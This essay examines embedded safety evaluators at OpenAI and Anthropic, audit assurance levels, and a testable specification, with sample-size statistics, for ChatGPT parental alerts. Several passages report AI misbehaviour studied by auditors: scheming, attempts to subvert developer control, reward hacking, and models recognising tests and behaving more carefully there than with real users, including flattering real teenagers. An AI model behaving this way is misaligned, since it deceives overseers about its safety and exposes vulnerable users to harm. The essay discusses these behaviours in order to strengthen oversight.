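On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research tests whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Transluce will also disclose what access it asked for and what OpenAI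 refused.

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

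In September, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Mowshowitz welcomed the pilots because OpenAI ran them voluntarily, but agreed that they fell short of Altman's pledge.

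Access to staff would matter just as much for checking crisis safeguards. An inspector could learn more from a reviewer's message about a backlog on Saturday night than from any written policy.

OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). That is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if parental alerts failed, a delay would leave parents relying on broken alerts for longer.

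### Is user wellbeing in their scope?

Neither company has named user wellbeing as a subject for its embedded assessors. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that its first assessments cover "alignment and safeguards for models during training and internal use". Apollo will look for attempts by models to subvert their developers' control, and METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will review tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored. Manipulation is the closest of these to the harms families describe, but the agreement doesn't mention suicide, delusions or parental alerts.

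Anthropic's terms are broader, since METR can report on the company's risks, incidents and safeguards. In principle this could include a crisis banner that failed to appear. But Anthropic does not share data about customers, and an assessor would need some of that data to judge how Claude treats people in crisis. 春夏冬 describes Anthropic's other partners as concentrating on biological and chemical weapons and on testing models and safeguards.

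Earlier outside testing had the same priorities. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside assessments of long-running autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* at least provides a structure the company could reuse, including procedures for settling disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Transluce would be an obvious candidate for a wellbeing assessment because it has already run the largest outside study of chatbots and users in crisis.

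Who should pay evaluators is also unsettled. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. But it pays the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluation work because the pooled or government funding it would prefer doesn't exist. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic hopes to propose, by 15 December, ways for governments to support embedded evaluators.

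Anthropic compares its assessors to bank examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison fits the assessors' access better than their authority. An examiner's agency can order a bank to change, but Anthropic can carry on as before even if METR publishes a damning report.

### How much assurance can an audit give?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more complete system. It defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a company's safety and security claims, based on deep, secure access to non-public information. Unlike the embedded pilots, these audits would explicitly cover addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. The paper's authors include Steven Adler, who had asked OpenAI to show its work on mental health, and staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, organisations that could gain from more auditing.

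Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. Lower levels rely more on what the company provides and concern a particular system. Higher levels take less on trust and look at the whole organisation. Applied to parental alerts, the scale might work like this:

- **AAL-1:** The auditor tests the alerts and examines records that OpenAI supplies. It can conclude that the alerts worked during the test, provided the records are accurate.
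- **AAL-2:** The auditor gets more internal information, chooses which records to inspect and interviews the people who review flagged chats. It might find that alerts slow down at night because too few reviewers are working.
- **AAL-3:** The auditor also confirms for itself that the logs are complete and that the system it examined is the one families use.
- **AAL-4:** The auditor can rule out significant deception, such as special treatment for accounts that OpenAI recognises as tests.

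Brundage and colleagues regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline. They want the most advanced companies to reach AAL-2 soon. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible for a frontier AI company as a whole.

A narrow promise is easier to verify than a whole company. An auditor could run several hundred secret tests of the alert system, then look for each one in OpenAI's logs. If all the tests appear with the right times, the logs probably don't leave out many real cases. This check would make a false record much harder to maintain, though it wouldn't amount to AAL-3.

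The auditor also has to be independent. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They want standard contracts, so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and alternatives to having companies pay their own auditors. For chatbots, lawmakers could charge each company a fee based on its number of users and let a regulator assign the auditor.

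### A full specification for one promise

OpenAI says it aims to notify parents within an hour of a worrying message. The specification below turns that aim into a promise an auditor could test. The figures are invented, and clinicians, parents and teenagers should help choose the real ones.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Promise | ChatGPT alerts the parent within 60 minutes in at least 95% of serious cases. In fewer than 1% of cases does the parent still have no alert after 24 hours. |
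| Serious risk | At least two of three independent clinicians judge, under published criteria, that the teenager needs an adult's help that day. The criteria cover suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. |
| Clock | It starts when the teenager sends the message and stops when the alert reaches the parent's phone or inbox. |
| Accounts covered | Every linked account, from the moment ChatGPT tells the parent that alerts are working. |
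| Test accounts | 300 pairs of teenager and parent accounts that OpenAI can't identify, with varied ages, locations, devices and histories. |
| Test conversations | One different serious conversation for each pair, spread across days, nights and weekends. |
| Pass mark | At most 8 of the 300 alerts take longer than an hour, and none is still missing after 24 hours. |
| False-alarm limit | At most 3 alerts from another 300 harmless conversations. Clinicians also judge at most 20% of a sample of 400 real alerts unwarranted. |
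| Live-use figures | Linked accounts, flagged conversations, alerts sent and withheld, the share sent within an hour, the longest wait, and an estimate of missed cases. |
| Publication | The auditor publishes within 30 days of the end of each quarter. OpenAI has 10 of those days to correct factual errors, but has no veto. |
| Remedy | After a failure, OpenAI tells every linked parent within three days, withdraws the one-hour claim and pays for a new test within 60 days. A second failure brings a penalty fixed in advance by law or settlement. |

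The test should include harmless conversations that look dangerous at first glance, such as a history essay about suicide, bleak song lyrics or a teenager asking how to support a grieving friend. Without them, OpenAI could pass by alerting parents to almost everything.

The serious tests would add only about three cases a day if spread over a quarter, so they shouldn't delay help for real teenagers. A regulator could hold a sealed list of the test accounts and step in if OpenAI was about to send the police to an invented child's home.

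Some alerts could do harm, particularly if the parent is violent. Reviewers should be able to withhold an alert in such cases and find the teenager another source of human help. OpenAI would then publish how often reviewers did this, so that it couldn't use the exception to hide slow or missing alerts.

Figures from real conversations matter because invented teenagers may be more explicit than real ones. Suppose clinicians confirm 4,000 serious cases among the conversations the system flagged in a quarter, and another 50,000 conversations scored just below the threshold for flagging. The auditor's clinicians read 1,000 of those 50,000 at random and judge 20 of them, or 2%, to be serious. That implies the system missed about 1,000 serious cases in that group, plausibly between roughly 600 and 1,500. On the central estimate, it caught at most 80% of all serious cases, so OpenAI would have broken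 its promise even if the system had passed every test with invented users.

### Why 300 tests?

The figure of 300 tests comes from the 3/*n* rule for clean test runs, where *p* is the share of serious cases in which the alert never arrives. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n*, the chance that all *n* tests are clean, to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. 300 clean tests therefore support a failure rate below 1%, while 30 would support only a rate below 10%. The specification allows no missing alerts because even one among the 300 would raise the upper bound to about 1.6%.

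The pass mark for late alerts follows the same reasoning. A system that was late in exactly 5% of cases would average 15 late alerts in 300 tests, and would have eight or fewer by luck only about 3% of the time. A system that was late in 2% of cases would meet this part of the pass mark about 85% of the time. A company would therefore need to do noticeably better than its promise to be confident of passing.

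All of this assumes that the tests are independent, but tests that use related prompts are not. If testers send 300 rewordings of one sentence, the detector may catch them all because it recognises that sentence. The testers would then have learned little more than they would from sending one message.

A common approximation divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tests built on each scenario and *r* measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose an auditor uses 30 scenarios ten times each and *r* is 0.3. The 300 tests then count as about 300/3.7, or 81, independent tests, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 3.7%.

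Liao and colleagues held 120 conversations with each chatbot, repeating each of 12 scenarios ten times. With the same *r*, these would give about as much information as 32 independent conversations. That is enough to reveal the very large differences they found between products, but not to show that a dangerous reply is rare. Repeating a scenario still helps show whether a chatbot answers it consistently.

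### Privacy, gaming and cost

Most of the specification doesn't require anyone outside OpenAI to read a real teenager's chats. The test accounts are invented, and timestamps show how long real alerts took. Outside clinicians would have to read real messages only to judge missed cases and unwarranted alerts, and they could do this on OpenAI's premises with names removed. Brundage and colleagues also suggest letting an AI summarise information too sensitive to share, but a summary could easily omit the vague remark that should have caused concern.

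An intimate conversation can identify a teenager even after names are removed, because it may mention a school or a recent death. OpenAI should explain the audit when families link accounts and let them keep their chats out of it. It should also publish the share of families that refuse, since their teenagers may differ from the rest.

Companies may also train their models to pass the test. This can be useful, because a model that learns to ask about safety in 500 varied situations may learn to do so in others. To check whether it has, the auditor can publish some example conversations, keep the rest secret and replace some of the secret ones each quarter. If a model scores much better on the published conversations than on the secret ones, its training probably hasn't carried over well to new situations.

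Checking is harder when a model can recognise a test. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. METR (2026) had already warned that such awareness might weaken the results of Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, and Apollo's joint research with OpenAI found that awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how models behave. If a test uses an invented teenager who seems too tidy to be real, a chatbot might respond with great care but still flatter real teenagers.

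An auditor can make this less likely by using long, untidy conversations, and can check for it by comparing test results with real use. If clinicians judge 2% of test replies harmful but 10% of replies in similar real conversations, the test makes the chatbot look safer than it is. Parental alerts are somewhat less vulnerable to this problem because a separate detector and human reviewers decide whether to send them. But the reviewers might also learn to spot test accounts, which is another reason to vary them.

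Frequent updates can make any audit result obsolete. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they propose that findings lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold. For parental alerts, OpenAI could notify the auditor whenever it changed the detector, the threshold or how it staffs reviews. The auditor could also run ten tests a day between full audits. If the share of late alerts rose from 2% to 20%, a week of these tests would average 14 late alerts instead of one or two.

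A small company may struggle to pay for all this. If each of the 600 test conversations took half an hour, testers would need 300 hours, which would cost $18,000 at $60 an hour. Hiring clinicians and inspecting records could make the total several times higher. OpenAI could easily afford that, but it could be a serious burden for a start-up with a few thousand users.

Lawmakers could require full audits only above a certain number of users and ask smaller companies to run cheap shared tests such as VERA-MH. Exempting small companies completely would be a mistake, because a small companion app can be more dangerous to each user than a large assistant. A small company can also make a weaker promise, such as a failure rate below 5%, which it might claim after running 60 independent tests in which every alert arrived.
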